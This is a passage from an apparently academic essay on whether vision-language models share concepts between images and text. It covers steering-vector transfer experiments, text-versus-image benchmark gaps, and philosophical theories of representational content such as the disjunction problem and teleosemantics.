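The swap changes which components are allowed to work normally, but it does not move a state from the image version into the text version. It shows that two largely different sets of components can do the same job after the model has processed the data. This matters more to the question of shared concepts than the low overlap does, because different vehicles can play the same part in thought. But the components that process the list cannot replace those that process the image, so there is no evidence of a common procedure while the model is processing the data.

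Nikankin and colleagues then compared the states an image produced with those the matching text produced. The two sets of states became more similar from layer to layer, but they were most alike only after the later positions had already received the image information they used. By then, the visual states resembled the textual ones but had little effect on the answer, much like the idle state in the cup example.

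The researchers then tried making those states available sooner. They ran the model on an image, recorded the visual states in a later layer, and ran it again with those states inserted into an earlier layer. Accuracy on the image tasks rose by an average of 4.6 percentage points, which closed about 32 per cent of the gap between images and text. Pixtral-12B improved by 17.8 points at judging the mood of a scene, but no model improved by more than 2.4 points at recalling facts about people and landmarks.

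When the researchers treated the text versions in the same way, the gains were smaller in about 79 per cent of cases, which suggests that passing the data through more layers does not fully explain the improvement. They also tried many pairs of layers and reported the best, so the gains look larger than they would with a fixed choice. With those reservations, the experiment indicates that visual states work better when they are more like textual ones, and that the models already produce such states but do not make full use of them.

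### Carrying a word's vector into a vision model

The strongest evidence for sharing would come from taking a state from a model trained only on text and using it to control a model that processes images. Murphy and Brostow (2026), in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space*, did this with several language models, including the text-only Llama-3.1-8B. Earlier tests of the Platonic representation hypothesis had mostly compared networks' states, but Murphy and Brostow compared how changing those states affects the output. Their main experiment has four steps.

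1. They find a vector for each word in the language model. Imagine raising one number in a middle layer very slightly and recording how much the model's score for "elephant" changes, at that position or later. Doing this for every number in the layer gives a list of effects, and averaging the list over many texts gives the vector for "elephant". If the layer had two numbers, and raising each by 0.01 changed the score by 0.03 and −0.01, the vector would be (3, −1). It points in the direction that raises the score fastest. Murphy and Brostow compute these effects with calculus, using an existing technique called the Jacobian lens.

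2. They find a vector for the same words in Qwen3-VL-2B, which takes images and text. Here they use the last layer of its image network, before the visual states join the text. The vector for "elephant" in this layer is the change to the image patches that does most to make the model answer "elephant".

3. They look for one rotation *R*, again allowing a reflection, that brings the language model's vectors as close as possible to Qwen3-VL's across 1,446 words. Suppose each vector has two numbers, and "cat" is (1, 0) in one model and (0, 1) in the other, while "ship" is (0, 1) in one and (−1, 0) in the other. A quarter turn fits both words. It then predicts that a word at (0.6, 0.8) in the first model will be at (−0.8, 0.6) in the second.

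4. They choose two objects whose names played no part in fitting the rotation, such as an elephant and a dog. They add *R*(elephant − dog) to the patches of a photograph of a dog and ask Qwen3-VL what it shows. The added vector is only 8 per cent as long as a typical patch vector.

When the researchers steered Qwen3-VL with vectors from three text-only models, it named the new object in 91 per cent of tests, compared with 99 per cent when they used its own vectors. Without steering, it named the new object in less than 0.1 per cent of tests.

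The effect was also local. The researchers put two photographs of the same kind of object side by side and changed the patches of only one. The model reported the new object in that half alone in 92 per cent of tests, compared with 90 per cent when that half was a real photograph of the new object. The rate was zero when the researchers fitted the rotation on wrongly paired words, so an arbitrary disturbance of the image does not produce the effect. The 92 per cent is an average over four source models, one of which, Gemma-3-12B, was also trained on images.

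The vector might still work by making the model name the new object whatever the image shows. To check this, Murphy and Brostow added the same difference vector between the old and new objects to images that did not contain the old one. The model named the new object in 38 per cent of unrelated photographs and 26 per cent of plain grey images. So the vector sometimes produces the name regardless of the image, but this cannot account for most of its effect on photographs that contain the old object.

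They also asked ten questions that never named the object, such as whether it was alive, had wheels or could fly. Where the right answers for the two objects differed, the steered model gave the answer for the new object 74 per cent of the time. The rate was 6 per cent without steering, 9 per cent with random or wrongly matched vectors, and at most 21 per cent when the researchers wrote the new word in the prompt instead. A vector that only made the model more likely to say "elephant" would not have this effect. This is the most important control for shared concepts, because it tests some of what follows from something being an elephant.

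It is less clear how much of this depends on the language model. Murphy and Brostow also tried vectors from GloVe, an older method that gives each word one fixed vector based on the words that occur near it. When rotated in the same way, these vectors gave the correct name for the new object in 51 per cent of tests. Simple statistics about which words occur near each other are therefore enough in about half of the cases, although the language models did much better.

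The results also show that comparing geometry can miss a connection. In the last layer of Qwen3-VL's image network, the arrangement of the output-changing vectors was detectably similar to that in the language models, but the arrangement of average states for different words was not. When both kinds of vector were fitted on the same 512 words, rotating the output-changing vectors produced the new object's name in 80 per cent of tests, compared with 41 per cent for rotating the states. The difference shrank to 58 against 47 per cent when the researchers used clean pictures of single objects, so clutter in the photographs had caused much of it.

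Murphy and Brostow also transferred vectors to the image generator SDXL. They prompted SDXL for a photo of one object and added the rotated difference between that object's vector and another's. SDXL drew the new object in 55 per cent of images, and in 26 per cent for 229 further kinds of object. The vectors changed the pictures, but they entered through SDXL's text encoders, so the experiment does not show that the language model shares states with the part of SDXL that draws.

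### Why a rotation is informative

The lengths and angles that a rotation preserves affect how the network behaves. Suppose the vectors for "dog", "puppy" and "carburettor" are (3, 0), (2, 1) and (0, 2). If we push the state one unit in the direction of "dog", each word's score changes by its vector's component in that direction. "Dog" rises by 3, "puppy" by 2 and "carburettor" by 0. Rotating all three vectors together leaves these numbers unchanged.

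Murphy and Brostow also prove the converse: if steering has the same pattern of side effects in two models, up to an overall scale, then a rotation must connect their vectors. So if a rotation works, that is evidence that "dog" is related to other words in similar ways in both models. Such a similarity in relations is closer to a concept's role in thought than a similarity between resting states would be.

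The match is only approximate. The researchers rotated vectors from one language model into another of a different family, then compared their side effects across 2,499 other words with those of the receiving model's own vectors. The correlation was 0.78 in the middle layers and 0.72 in later ones, compared with about zero when they fitted the rotation on wrongly paired words. A more flexible linear map, which can also stretch the space, reached 0.85 and 0.78.

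### Classifiers that saw no text

Qwen3-VL had learned from images paired with text, so its image network may have acquired the structure of language during training. To rule this out, Murphy and Brostow used 19 image classifiers trained on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 categories. The classifiers learned to produce a category number for each photograph and were given no text.

The researchers fitted a rotation on some of the category names and tested it on 120 others, after removing close relatives of the test categories from the fitting set. Adding a language model's rotated vector to the image patches multiplied the odds of the intended category, relative to the others, by about 20. The average effect was positive for all 437 pairs of a classifier and a language model. Vectors from the classifiers also raised the scores of the right words in the language models.

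A category that starts near the bottom of a list of 1,000 can have its odds multiplied by twenty and still be far from the top. On a logarithmic scale, the effect was only 23 per cent of what the classifier's own vector achieved. Even with the more flexible map and a later layer, the intended category rose from an average rank of 495 to 94, and reached the top five on only a little over 20 per cent of images. The transferred vectors therefore usually change Qwen3-VL's answer, but in the classifiers they mostly shift the scores without changing the top-ranked category.

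About two-thirds of the gain also went to closely related categories. The intended category gained more than any of its close relatives in 47 per cent of tests, compared with 29 per cent expected by chance. A vector for one breed of dog might therefore mostly push the classifier towards dogs in general. The two kinds of model share something coarser than the individual category, plus a weak signal for the category itself.

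Another problem with calling these classifiers free of language is that ImageNet's categories come from WordNet, a database of English word meanings, and people decided which photographs belong to each one. A classifier that has learned to sort photographs correctly under 1,000 English nouns has learned where language users drew the boundaries between those nouns, even though it never saw the nouns themselves.

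The labels cannot explain everything, because as bare numbers they contain no information that a beagle is more like a wolf than like a ship, just as the place code for line lengths contained no information about which lengths were close. The classifier has to get those similarities from the photographs. The trained layers also matter, because steering became 3.5 times weaker when the researchers randomized those layers' weights.

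Networks that learn from images without labels would be a better test. Murphy and Brostow tried 14 of these, from the DINOv2 and DINOv3 families, and trained one simple layer on top to produce the ImageNet categories. The networks' ordinary states agreed to some extent with those of the language models. But their output-changing vectors agreed less well than vectors from networks with random weights did, and the agreement fell as the networks grew. Murphy and Brostow conclude that this kind of agreement seems to require training all the way to a meaningful output.

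That supports the objection about human labels. Some similarity in the states arises from images alone, but the similarity that lets a word steer a classifier appears only when the network has been trained on distinctions that people chose. A possible exception is V-JEPA 2, which learned from videos by predicting hidden parts of them. Murphy and Brostow could transfer vectors for actions between it and other video models. But these vectors reached the part trained without labels through an elaborate classifier of four attention layers, which Meta had trained on human categories of action. A cleaner way to separate the two explanations would be to train image networks on groupings found by an algorithm, without human categories, and then try to steer them with words.

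The similarity is still real. People also learn many of their categories from others who correct them, and a child's concept of a dog is still a concept. But the labels make these classifiers weak evidence for a different claim, that pictures and text independently lead to the same categories because the world itself is divided that way.

### Referent, information and concept

A successful transfer is better evidence than similar geometry that two states share a referent, because if the rotation had carried "elephant" to the place that Qwen3-VL uses for cows, the model would have answered "cow". But the experimenters fitted the rotation using 1,446 correctly paired words, so the correspondence between states did not come from the models alone. Also, changing a state shows what it does, which is not quite the same as what it is about. A direction that makes a model answer "elephant" could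 be about elephants, or only about when to use the word.

These experiments do not suggest that pictures and text give a network the same information. Murphy and Brostow added the same vector to every patch they steered, so it could not encode where the elephant's trunk was or which way the animal faced. The "eyes" feature responds to very different drawings, so the details that distinguish them must be elsewhere in the model's state. This fits Dretske's account of concepts.

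The evidence for a shared concept is mixed. The strongest is the 74 per cent on questions about legs, wheels and flight, where a vector from a model trained only on text led to many of the same conclusions as a real photograph. "Say smile" affected drawings in two different codes, which also suggests a reusable state. But Nikankin and colleagues found that models at first process images and text with different components, and CLIP could mistake the name of a thing for the thing.

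The experiments have also barely tested how concepts combine. Murphy and Brostow's main tests used single words, and their image tests used the names of objects. In a stricter test, researchers would take a vector for "empty" from a language model, add it to the patches that show a full cup, and ask whether anything would spill if someone tipped the cup over. The test with "not" that the dot grid suggested would be even harder.

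## Giving a model the same content as text and as an image

Steering requires access to a network's activations, which outside researchers rarely have for the strongest commercial models. A simpler test is to give a model the same problem as text and as an image, then compare its answers. If a picture and a sentence lead the model to the same concept, it should draw the same conclusions from both.

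The text-image performance gap is a model's accuracy on the text versions of a set of problems minus its accuracy on the image versions. If it solves 80 of 100 problems from text and 65 from images, the gap is 15 percentage points. The comparison is valid only if the problems are the same. In *Rethinking Domain Specialization for Open-Ended Scientific Reasoning in Astronomy Language Models* (2026), GPT-5.5 scored 0.708 on text-only questions and 0.589 on questions with an image, but the two sets contained different questions, so the second score may be lower just because its questions were harder.

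Tests that give a model the same content as text and as an image come in two kinds. Chess players can write down a position as a line of letters and numbers, in a notation called FEN. A researcher who wants an image of the position can photograph that line or draw the board. The photograph is a picture of words, like the photographed page in Haugeland's example. A model that reads it correctly has the same string as before, so the photograph mainly tests reading. In the drawing, a knight's place corresponds to its place on the board. Only images of this second kind directly test whether a pictorial and a symbolic input lead to the same conclusions.

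### Pictures of things

*IsoBench* (Fu, Guo and colleagues, 2024) tested models on 1,887 problems about mathematical functions, graphs (points joined by lines), science and chess. Each problem came as an image and in at least one text version, so a function might appear as a plotted curve and as a formula. Claude 3 Opus averaged 72.0 per cent from text and 43.3 per cent from images, and GPT-4 Turbo averaged 68.9 and 50.2 per cent. GPT-4 Turbo was right only 5.9 per cent of the time on the very basic task of saying whether a plotted line had two or three corners, where guessing would have given 50 per cent.

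The chess problems show how hard it is to match the content of a text and an image. In one task, the models had to say who had won a game. GPT-4 Turbo was right 85.7 per cent of the time from a list of the moves and 54.3 per cent from an image of the final board. But a list of moves contains the whole game, which nobody can recover from the final board. GPT-4 Turbo scored 50.4 per cent when the text was in FEN, which describes only a position. That was slightly worse than its score from the image.

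These models are long out of date. *SEAM* (Tang, Jiao and colleagues, 2025) tested 21 newer ones on 3,200 four-option questions. It paired FEN with images of chessboards, text strings for molecules with structural diagrams, a text notation for tunes with sheet music, and tables of a graph's connections with drawings of the graph. The table shows the percentage accuracy of two of the strongest models.

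| Subject | GPT-5, text | GPT-5, image | Claude Opus 4.1, text | Claude Opus 4.1, image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | 71.0 | 74.6 | 80.6 | 71.8 |
| Chemistry | 91.0 | 75.8 | 94.5 | 85.1 |
| Music | 80.6 | 34.3 | 58.1 | 34.8 |
| Graphs | 79.1 | 68.4 | 97.4 | 39.4 |

GPT-5 probably reads sheet music badly, since guessing would have given 25 per cent. It would be odd to infer instead that it has one concept of a chess position but two of a melody. Tang and colleagues traced some of the errors to the way models take in their input. Models reported nonexistent connections in a graph when the border between two image patches was close to where lines crossed. Text causes similar problems, because a model may receive "PP", which is FEN for two neighbouring pawns, as a single token.

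Accuracy also hides whether a model gives the same answer to both versions of a question. Suppose it answers correctly with probability *p* from text and *q* from an image, and otherwise picks one of the three wrong options at random. If the two answers have nothing to do with each other, they agree with probability

*pq* + (1 − *p*)(1 − *q*)/3

This formula extends one that Tang and colleagues give for equal accuracies. For GPT-5's average accuracies of 0.804 from text and 0.632 from images, it gives a chance agreement of 0.53. The most agreement these accuracies allow is 0.83, which would require GPT-5 to be right from text whenever it was right from the image, and to give the same wrong answer from the image whenever it was wrong from text. Actual agreement was 0.63, about a third of the way from chance to the maximum. Even this may overstate the connection, since two unrelated procedures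 would also tend to agree on easy questions.

Giving a model both text and an image adds no information when they carry the same facts. In *Compose and Fuse* (2025), which reran IsoBench problems, adding the image to the text brought little or no improvement. In SEAM, however, GPT-5's accuracy on graphs rose to 99.9 per cent with both, while Claude Opus 4.1 did slightly worse than with text alone. GPT-5's result fits Larkin and Simon's argument that some inferences are easier from a drawing and others from a table. *Think Visually, Reason Textually* (2025) similarly reports that on ARC, a set of coloured-grid puzzles, images were better for finding the rule behind a puzzle and text was better for applying it.

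Chess diagrams are still partly notation, since a player has to learn that a small horse's head stands for a knight. In *TokenSwap*, Hua, Bishop and colleagues (2026) used pictures of ordinary things instead, putting them in place of words such as "cards" and "aces" in 1,516 questions from MMLU, a test of general knowledge. All 42 models did worse with the pictures, by 4.2 to 47.4 points and 19.6 on average.

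When Hua and colleagues restored the words and added blank white images, accuracy changed by no more than 1 point, so input length did not cause the accuracy gap between words and pictures. When they replaced each word with an image of the printed word, the gap was much smaller than with pictures of things. Most of the gap therefore came from identifying the right concept from a picture of a thing.

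The pictures may explain part of that loss. A picture of an ace also shows a suit, without indicating whether the suit matters. When two people were tested on a sample of the pictures, one identified the intended concept in 92 per cent and the other in 89 per cent. Questions contained 4.6 pictures on average, so someone who was right 92 per cent of the time would identify every picture in about 68 per cent of questions (0.92^4.6), if the errors were independent and the surrounding words gave no help. Hua and colleagues reduced this problem by keeping only questions that Gemini 2.0 Flash could still answer from captions of the pictures. But they also kept only questions it had answered correctly from the original text, which may favour text. When they filtered the questions with GPT-5-mini instead, the smallest gap rose from 4.2 to 7.7 points, although the ranking of nine models stayed the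 same.

Eight models took both this test and SEAM. Their accuracy on the two tests was strongly correlated, but the sizes of their gaps were not (r = −0.03). A model's gap on one benchmark is therefore weak evidence of how well it connects pictures and symbols in general.

Gaps also remain in models released later in 2026. In *ChemArgus*, Guo, Cui and colleagues (2026) gave models long chemistry problems with the figures either as images or as written descriptions. On whole problems, Claude Opus 5 earned 61.5 per cent of the marks with descriptions and 53.8 per cent with images, while GPT-5.6 Sol earned 29.8 and 23.2 per cent respectively. Gemini 3.8 Flash did slightly better with images, earning 48.5 per cent compared with 46.5 per cent with descriptions. Claude Opus 5 also did better with images, by 3.2 points, when it answered one part at a time and was given the correct result of the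 previous part.

The descriptions contained what a competent reader would take from each figure, so a model given the text had less left to interpret. GPT-5.6 Sol also marked the answers, including its own. Differences of two or three points may therefore mean very little, but the losses of 6.5 to 7.7 points for four of the seven models are harder to dismiss.

### Pictures of words

*Reading, Not Thinking* (Sun, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) covers seven models and seven benchmarks, using images that show text. For five benchmarks, the researchers printed the questions in black on a white background, and for the other two they used pages from scientific papers and Wikipedia. They compared five ways of presenting each question. The table gives the percentage accuracy of five of the models on GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths problems.

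| Input | Qwen3-VL-8B | InternVL3-8B | Qwen2.5-VL-32B | Pixtral-12B | GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everything as text | 93.6 | 78.0 | 95.1 | 3.8 | 95.8 |
| Everything in one image | 30.7 | 42.5 | 94.9 | 8.1 | 96.5 |
| Instruction as text, problem as image | 39.6 | 49.5 | 4.5 | 4.9 | 85.1 |
| The same, but transcribe and solve in one response | 18.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 77.9 |
| Transcribe first, then answer from the transcript alone | 94.8 | 87.9 | 96.1 | 55.1 | 68.2 |

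Qwen3-VL-8B lost 63 points when the problem was given as an image. It recovered all of them when it first transcribed the image and then received its own transcript as a new text prompt. So it could read the problems and solve them, but it usually failed when it had to do both at once. Of the seven models, only Qwen3-VL-8B and InternVL3-8B lost more than a fraction of a point when everything was in one image. GPT-5.2 lost nothing in that case, but it lost 11 points when only the instruction was given as text.

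Other results in the table have little to do with pictures. Qwen2.5-VL-32B's score fell from 94.9 to 4.5 per cent when the instruction moved from the image to text. Pixtral-12B scored 3.8 per cent from the original text and 55.1 per cent from its own transcript, even though a transcript cannot contain more of the problem than the original. The wording of the prompt or the form of the answers must have made a large difference, so a low score here doesn't always mean the model could not solve the problem.

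Sun and colleagues attribute the gap to the models' short responses when the question is an image. Qwen3-VL-8B's responses averaged 618 characters for text and 32 for images, too few to work through a problem. Fu and colleagues had noticed in 2024 that models gave more cursory answers to images. Sun and colleagues also classified 4,195 errors. Calculation errors made up 11.1 per cent of errors with text and 16.7 per cent with images, while the shares of factual and reasoning errors hardly changed. They conclude that image input suppresses step-by-step reasoning but leaves the model's knowledge intact.

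They tested this by collecting Qwen3-VL-8B's own worked solutions to text problems, keeping those with correct answers, and training the model to produce the same solutions from images of the problems. Its accuracy on images of new GSM8K problems rose from 30.7 to 92.7 per cent. In a variant of the training, leaving in the solutions with wrong answers lowered accuracy by only 1.3 points, though most of the solutions were probably correct anyway. Since the model had written all the solutions itself, it seems to have learned mainly to write out its steps for images, as it already did for text.

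Training on MMLU instead of maths also reduced the GSM8K gap, from 62.9 to 8.6 points, which again suggests a general habit. But on MMLU, the gap shrank from 7.4 to 0.5 points while accuracy on images rose by only 0.7. Most of that narrowing must have come from lower accuracy on text, so it isn't evidence of a better connection between text and images.

It is less clear which part of the model caused the problem. Sun and colleagues reached the 92.7 per cent accuracy by changing only the language part. When they changed only the image network, accuracy still reached 85.3 per cent. The language part could therefore reason at length about images if it received suitable vectors, and the image network's original vectors were good enough for a language part trained to use them. This fits Nikankin and colleagues' finding that visual states work better when they are more like textual ones.

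*Seeing Isn't Enough* (2026) supports part of this diagnosis. On MATH-500, a set of harder maths problems, every model did worse when given the problems as images instead of text, although the models could extract the text from the images well. The paper attributes the drop to difficulty reasoning directly from the image.

### Reading or reasoning

Liu, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *VISTA-Bench*, attribute models' lower scores on questions shown as images to difficulty reading the text. They gave over 30 models 1,500 questions, both as text and as images of that text. For 1,000 of the questions, both versions came with the same separate picture, such as one of the scene being asked about. GPT-5.2 lost 11.7 points when the question was an image, while Gemini 3.1 Pro lost 1.6 and the small model MiMo-VL-7B-RL only 0.3. GLM-4.1V-9B-Thinking lost 3.1 points overall, but 9.2 with a font like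 brush handwriting and almost none with large, clear type.

Liu and colleagues then used separate text-recognition programs to transcribe the images and gave the models the transcripts. Qwen3-VL-8B scored 56.0 per cent with the best program's transcripts, compared with 52.3 from the images and 59.1 from the original text. InternVL3.5-8B scored 56.9, 50.2 and 59.3 per cent respectively. Liu and colleagues take the remaining gaps of 3.1 and 2.4 points between transcripts and original text as a sign that models treat pixels and text tokens differently even apart from recognition errors.

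That conclusion does not follow, because the models received the transcripts as ordinary text tokens, so their handling of images of text cannot explain the remaining gap. The transcripts must have contained errors or lost something useful, such as the layout of a formula. Transcription removed 3.7 points of the gap for Qwen3-VL-8B and 6.7 for InternVL3.5-8B, and that part is the evidence of a problem within the models. It could reflect either poor reading by the models or shorter reasoning.

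The two studies disagree less than their conclusions suggest. Both tested Qwen3-VL-8B on MMLU and found a gap of about 7.5 points. Sun and colleagues found that the model's own transcript closed the whole gap in maths but only about a third of it on MMLU. Maths problems take several steps, so a model that stops writing them out loses a lot of accuracy. Many MMLU questions depend more on knowing a fact, so misreading a term may do more harm there than skipping steps. Liu and colleagues also found that asking for step-by-step reasoning made little difference to Qwen3-VL-8B on MMLU but helped InternVL3.5-8B considerably. How much of the gap comes from misreading and how much from skipped reasoning seems to depend on both the task and the model.

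Shortened reasoning explains the gap less convincingly for pictures of things. Hua and colleagues found that asking three models to reason step by step did not reliably reduce the models' gaps. Models trained to reason had smaller gaps, averaging 10.1 points against 25.5 for the others, but they may differ in other ways.

### What a gap shows about concepts

Someone who can divide 144 by 12 might struggle to divide CXLIV by XII without first converting the numerals. We wouldn't infer from this that the person lacks the concept of twelve or has two concepts of it. Ava, by contrast, has two concepts of Venus and doesn't know that they refer to the same planet. A gap between a model's accuracy on text and on images could come from difficulty working in one format, or from having two concepts that the model doesn't connect.

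Qwen3-VL-8B's trouble with images of maths problems looks more like the trouble with Roman numerals. Transcription removes it, and so does training that mostly teaches the model to write out its steps. But training can create a connection that was missing, just as telling Ava about Venus would. The training's success therefore shows that the images already gave the model the information it needed, but not that the model already connected them with the right concepts.

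Asking a model to state the rule as well as give an answer provides better evidence. *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning* (2025) did this with ConceptARC, a set of grid puzzles that each illustrate a simple concept. Models did far worse when they were given the grids as images than as text, but with images they were better at stating the intended rule than at applying it. If a model states the right rule and then fills in the wrong squares, its accuracy underestimates how much it got from the picture.

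Inconsistent answers are also hard to trace to a cause inside the network. *Same Content, Different Answers* (van Sprang, Samson and colleagues, 2025) tested 15 models with words as text, as images and as a mixture of the two. None was consistent, even when the study controlled for reading errors. Models with more similar vectors for the text and image versions gave more consistent answers, which suggests that distance between the vectors causes the disagreement. However, *Understanding Cross-Modal Inconsistency through Representation Subspaces in Omni Models* (Cho and Park, 2026) compared answers to sounds and images and found that a state inside the network can predict disagreement without causing it.

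Equal accuracy does not prove that a model uses one shared state either. Two different sets of components can produce the same answers, as the circuit comparison showed, and Anderson's argument implies that behaviour alone could not rule this out. When the images are pictures of words, equal accuracy may show only that the model reads well. In a stricter behavioural test, researchers would teach a model something new in one form and test it in the other. For example, they could train it on texts stating that an invented animal is venomous, and on separate photographs of the animal whose labels do not mention venom. They could then show it a new photograph and ask whether the animal is safe to touch.

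Even in this test, a model that writes out its reasoning might first name the animal and then answer from that name, as Qwen3-VL-8B answered from its transcripts. The picture and the text would then lead to the same conclusion because the model had turned both into the same written word. Researchers would have to require an immediate answer, or look inside the network, to find out whether the model had got from the photograph to the concept without writing the name first.

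## What fixes the content of a network's states

Tarng and colleagues found a feature in Claude that responded to eyes in two kinds of drawing code and to prose about eyes. Suppose a model that accepts images as well as text has a similar "eye state", which is active when, and only when, the input contains a drawing of an eye or the word "eye". An experimenter would probably label the state "eye", but it might mean "an eye or the word 'eye'", or that the word is likely to come up soon, or nothing at all. We need a theory of content to choose between these interpretations. Such a theory has to explain, for example, why the thought that blossoms are forming is about blossoms and not about flying pigs (*Teleological Theories of Mental Content*, Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2004).

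Chalmers (2025), in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, identifies two principles behind most theories of what fixes a state's content. The information principle ties content to the state's causes, and the use principle ties it to the state's effects. Experimenters who look for the inputs that activate a feature rely on the information principle, while those who use the feature to steer the network rely on the use principle. According to Chalmers, many philosophers think neither principle is enough. The information principle works well for perception but less well for abstract concepts such as democracy, and the use principle often leaves content unsettled.

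### Causal theories and the disjunction problem

The simplest proposal is that a state is about whatever causes it. On Dretske's definition, a state carries the information that something is so only if it makes this certain. Suppose that 60 per cent of the inputs that activate the eye state contain a drawing of an eye and the other 40 per cent contain the word. Then

P(drawing | active) = 0.6

P(word | active) = 0.4

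P(drawing or word | active) = 1

The eye state carries the information that either a drawing or a word is present, but not which one. If content were simply the information a state carries, the eye state would mean "a drawing of an eye or the word 'eye'".

Fodor called this the disjunction problem. It is serious because it makes error impossible. If a horse in poor light activates someone's dog state, we want to say they mistook a horse for a dog. But if the state means "dog or horse in poor light", the state is correct. Baker and colleagues give the example of electrical outlets, which people often see as faces. If a brain area responded to outlets exactly as it does to faces, and correlation alone fixed its content, it would accurately detect "faces or outlets", and seeing an outlet as a face would not count as an error.

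A further problem is that neither cause of the eye state is an eye. Williams (2025), in *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?*, considers the suggestion that a network's states correlate with words, which in turn correlate with things, but sees a significant obstacle in how often people talk about things that are absent, past or fictional. Drawings have the same problem, since most cartoon eyes don't depict a real eye. Even when an artist draws from life, the causal chain from the eye to the network includes the artist's memory, the lines on the page and the pixels. A causal theory has to explain why the content is the eye and not one of these later links. Roche and Sober, in *Disjunction and Distality*, call this the distality problem and argue that a theory has to solve it together with the disjunction problem.

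Dretske answered the disjunction problem by proposing that what a state responds to during learning fixes its content, so later responses to other things can be errors. Fodor objected that a horse in poor light would also have activated the dog state during learning if the learner had seen one. Training at least gives a network a definite learning period. But if the training data included both drawings and words, the eye state learned to respond to both, so its content still covers both.

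Fodor proposed a different solution, asymmetric dependence. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Theories of Mental Content* dates its first version to 1987. On this view, a state that both dogs and horses activate means "dog" if horses activate it only because dogs do. If dogs stopped activating it, horses would stop too, but dogs would still activate it if horses did not. In a network, researchers could approximate this test by cutting connections. However, Nikankin and colleagues' circuits suggest that images and text reach later layers by largely separate routes. Cutting the route from drawings of eyes would then leave the response to the word, and vice versa, so neither response would depend on the other. Fodor could say that both depend on a connection with real eyes, but a model that has received only drawings and text may have no such connection.

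Landau and Keren use the disjunction problem to argue against the Platonic representation hypothesis, since agreement between two networks does not establish what either one's states are about. They accept the weaker claim that networks trained on large datasets develop similar useful structures. They argue that to say what these structures represent, researchers would have to identify the states that carry content, explain how those states contribute to success and failure at a task, and trace their effects on later processing. Steering experiments such as Murphy and Brostow's provide some of the evidence about these effects, but they do not determine what counts as success.

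Landau and Keren also cite a 2026 paper by Gröger and colleagues, who showed that larger networks provide more opportunities for accidental agreement. When they corrected for this, much of the reported convergence disappeared, although some local agreement remained. Landau and Keren treat this result as a sign that the disjunction problem has practical consequences. I think accidental agreement and the disjunction problem are separate. Better statistics can remove accidental correlations, but the eye state responds reliably to both drawings and words, so no statistical correction would show which of the two it is about.

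### Training as a source of function

Teleological theories hold that a state's content depends on its function. Hearts pump blood and make noise, but their function is to pump, because pumping explains why animals have hearts. A state can fail to perform its function, just as a heart can fail to pump. A state whose function is to detect dogs misrepresents a horse when a horse activates it, even if horses in poor light do so reliably.

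It is harder to say exactly what a state is for. Toads have perceptual states that respond to small, dark, moving things, and evolution favoured these states because they helped toads catch flies. According to Goldstein and Levinstein's *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024), the philosopher Karen Neander concludes that the states represent small, dark, moving things. Williams applies Shea's account to frogs and reaches a different conclusion. Frogs kept snapping at little black things because most of these were flies, or food, so a frog that catches something inedible has failed. The two accounts assign different contents even though they agree about the biology. Cappelen and Dever's *Making AI Intelligible* (2024) reports Fodor's complaint that functions leave content indeterminate in this way.

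A network has no evolutionary history, but Goldstein and Levinstein compare its training with natural selection. Training repeatedly adjusts the weights to reduce the loss, which measures how far the network's outputs are from the desired ones. On their account, the function of a configuration of weights is its role in reducing the loss. Shea also allows functions to come from learning by feedback, without selection among competing individuals.

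The function of the eye state then depends on the feedback. Williams points out that a language model in pre-training learns to predict the next token of human text, so a false continuation counts as a success if it is the most likely one. Later training may reward answers that people prefer for their meaning. Williams imagines that Poland moves its capital from Warsaw to Kraków and most people do not hear about it. A model that still answers "Warsaw" fails if its task is to name the capital, but succeeds if its task is to predict what people write.

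The same difference affects pictures. Some butterflies have wing spots that look like eyes. Suppose people who caption pictures of these butterflies usually write "eyes". For a model trained only to predict captions, activating its eye state for the spots would be correct, because the state's function would be to signal when people write "eyes". If the feedback had instead depended on whether the animal could see with that part of its body, the same response would be an error. A teleological theory therefore makes the content depend on details of training that someone who examined only the finished network might not know.

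*The Presupposition Problem in Representation Genesis* (2026) argues that teleological theories are also limited because they explain which content a state has within a system that already uses its states, but not how the system came to use them. Researchers have to show that later layers use the "eyes" feature before asking what function training preserved it for. Tarng and colleagues showed such use for the "say smile" feature but not for "eyes".

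The best-known objection to teleological theories is Donald Davidson's swampman (1987). Lightning strikes a swamp and by chance produces a molecule-for-molecule duplicate of a person. The duplicate would talk and act exactly like the original but has no history of evolution or learning. On classical teleological theories, its states therefore have no functions and no content. *Teleosemantics and Swampman* describes an informal survey of philosophers in which this case was the main reason for rejecting such theories.

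A file of random numbers that happened to match a trained network's weights exactly would be a closer parallel than an ordinary copy, because the copy's weights result from the original's training. On a strict teleological theory, the eye state would have content in the trained network but not in the network with the randomly generated weights, even though both would give identical answers.

Landau and Keren find a useful reply in Shea's theory, on which a swampman has no settled content at first but gains it by interacting with its surroundings and learning which actions succeed. This reply does not help much with a network whose weights stay fixed, because such a network learns nothing from use. Shea also lets a state acquire a function by helping a system persist, so the accidental twin might gain content if people kept it running because its answers were good. But then its states would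 acquire content because of its users' decisions, with no change inside the network.

### Structure and Newman's objection

According to structural theories, such as Churchland's revised view, a state's content depends on its relations to other states. On this view, the eye state might be about eyes because its relations to the network's nose and wheel states match the relations of eyes to noses and wheels. Because these relations are part of the network's present organisation, the trained network and its accidental twin could have the same content.

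The mathematician Max Newman raised the classic objection in 1928, against Bertrand Russell's view that we know only the structure of the physical world. Suppose a network's states for "eye" and "nose" are close together, and its state for "wheel" is far from both. We can invent a relation that holds between a teapot and last Tuesday but not between either of them and Belgium. Under that relation, the three things have the same structure as the three states. We can do this for any structure and any collection with the same number of members. So if we say only that some relation makes the world match the network, we say little more than that the world contains enough things.

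Structural theorists reply that the network has to exploit the relation. Williams divides this into two conditions: later processing must be causally sensitive to the relation among the internal states, and the system's success must depend on how well that relation matches the world. The distances among states in a frog's brain might by chance match the distances among asteroids in another galaxy. Even if the frog's brain uses the distances among its states, their match with the asteroids does not explain how the frog catches flies.

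Williams finds some evidence of causal sensitivity in experiments by Merullo and colleagues, who asked a model about capital cities and extracted a vector that changed its answer from "Poland" to "Warsaw". When they added the vector to the model's state for China, the answer became "Beijing". The model thus seems to use a direction that stands for the relation between a country and its capital. However, adding the vector had no effect in 37 per cent of cases.

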